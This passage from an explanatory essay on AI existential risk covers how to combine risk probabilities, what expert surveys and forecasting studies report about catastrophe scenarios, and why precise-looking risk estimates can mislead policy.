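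Adding the probabilities of two events gives the chance that at least one happens only if they cannot happen together. Otherwise the overlap must be subtracted, as in the worked example. The error is small for small risks, since 0.06 + 0.06 gives 0.12 and the right answer is 0.115, but two risks of 0.6 each add up to an impossible 1.2. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each disaster gives the chance of avoiding them all only if the risks are independent. Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to multiply the chances of avoiding extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment because these outcomes overlap and may share causes.

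One way to add probabilities without double counting is to sort the outcomes into groups that don't overlap. Sienicki and Sienicki separate existential outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that do not, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human influence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening and that one in five has a permanent outcome. Catastrophes then contribute 2 percent to the existential risk. If the gradual route contributes another 1 percent, the total is 3 percent, and an analyst who studied only catastrophes would miss a third of it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates are lower bounds, because they cover only some of the scenarios.

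### What do surveys ask experts?

Where there are no records, researchers can ask experts. For *Survey on AI Existential Risk Scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios had been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by superintelligent AI, a war made worse by AI, and misuse. The 75 who responded disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely, and most were very unsure of their own answers.

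These answers are conditional, but they do not measure the links between risks. A respondent who gave war 20 percent would be estimating that war caused a fifth of such catastrophes, which would not show whether a war makes loss of control more likely.

Other surveys have been larger but less specific. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) cites a 2022 AI Impacts survey of 738 AI experts, in which the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". That figure covers every way AI could lead to such an outcome. AI Impacts also asked some respondents about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 10 percent, although the narrower outcome should be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily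 contradicted themselves, but the gap shows how much such figures can depend on wording and chance.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. Seventy-three percent thought that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said this about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. These ratings do not measure how likely the risks are, and equal concern about two risks does not mean that they are connected.

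Forecasting studies come closer to measuring these links. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4 percent if certain safeguards, including mandatory screening of DNA orders, were also in place. These are still opinions, but they quantify how much the AI capability might raise the risk and how much the safeguards might lower it.

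This study estimated how likely one risk would be given an AI capability, not given another societal-scale risk. None of these surveys asked how likely war would be with and without an AI race, or how likely a coup would be after a war. Bengio and colleagues used the institute's forecasts in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, so there is official interest in this kind of evidence.

### Do the numbers mislead?

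Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop whose participants doubted that more complicated models are worth building with the data now available. Extra detail can create a "false sense of accuracy" when the inputs are guesses. Modellers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but they have no such records for the AI catastrophes in question, which have never happened. Touzet and colleagues add that people tend to give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones.

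As this objection suggests, a small change in the numbers reverses the worked example's conclusion. Suppose a race raises each risk from 0.03 to 0.09, instead of from 0.02 to 0.10. Each disaster still has an overall probability of 0.06. But cutting the chance of a race to 0.1 now leaves a 0.070 chance of at least one disaster, so the perfect defence against war, which leaves 0.06, becomes the better choice. No available evidence could show which set of numbers is more accurate, though the choice of policy depends on it.

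People who avoid putting numbers on these links still guess at their strength, but without stating the guesses. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed 1,943 conclusions that speakers reached in arguments about AI risk, and found that 76 percent depended on at least one unstated premise. A government that chooses a treaty over a defence against war is assuming that the race makes a large difference, whether or not it writes 0.02 and 0.10 in a table. If it does write them down, a critic can challenge those two figures instead of the whole policy. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents software that extracts probabilistic models from written arguments. The software could make such challenges easier, although it would still need a source for the unstated premises.

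Modellers can also make their uncertainty clearer. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* recommends broad bands of likelihood over exact probabilities. Jackson and colleagues favour comparing several models built on different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total risk but all rank the same measure first, the ranking deserves more trust than any of the totals. This is convincing only if the models differ enough, since ten models that all leave out the AI race could produce the same ranking and all be wrong.

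The reply justifies building models, but not every use of them. A regulator who approved an AI system because its estimated risk was 0.9 percent and the legal limit was 1 percent would be relying on precision that the estimate doesn't have. A researcher could much more safely use the same model to find out which assumption matters most, which in the worked example is how much a race changes the other risks. Future surveys could ask experts how likely those risks are with a race and without one. The answers would still be guesses, but they would show whether people who disagree about the danger of war disagree about the race itself or about its effects.
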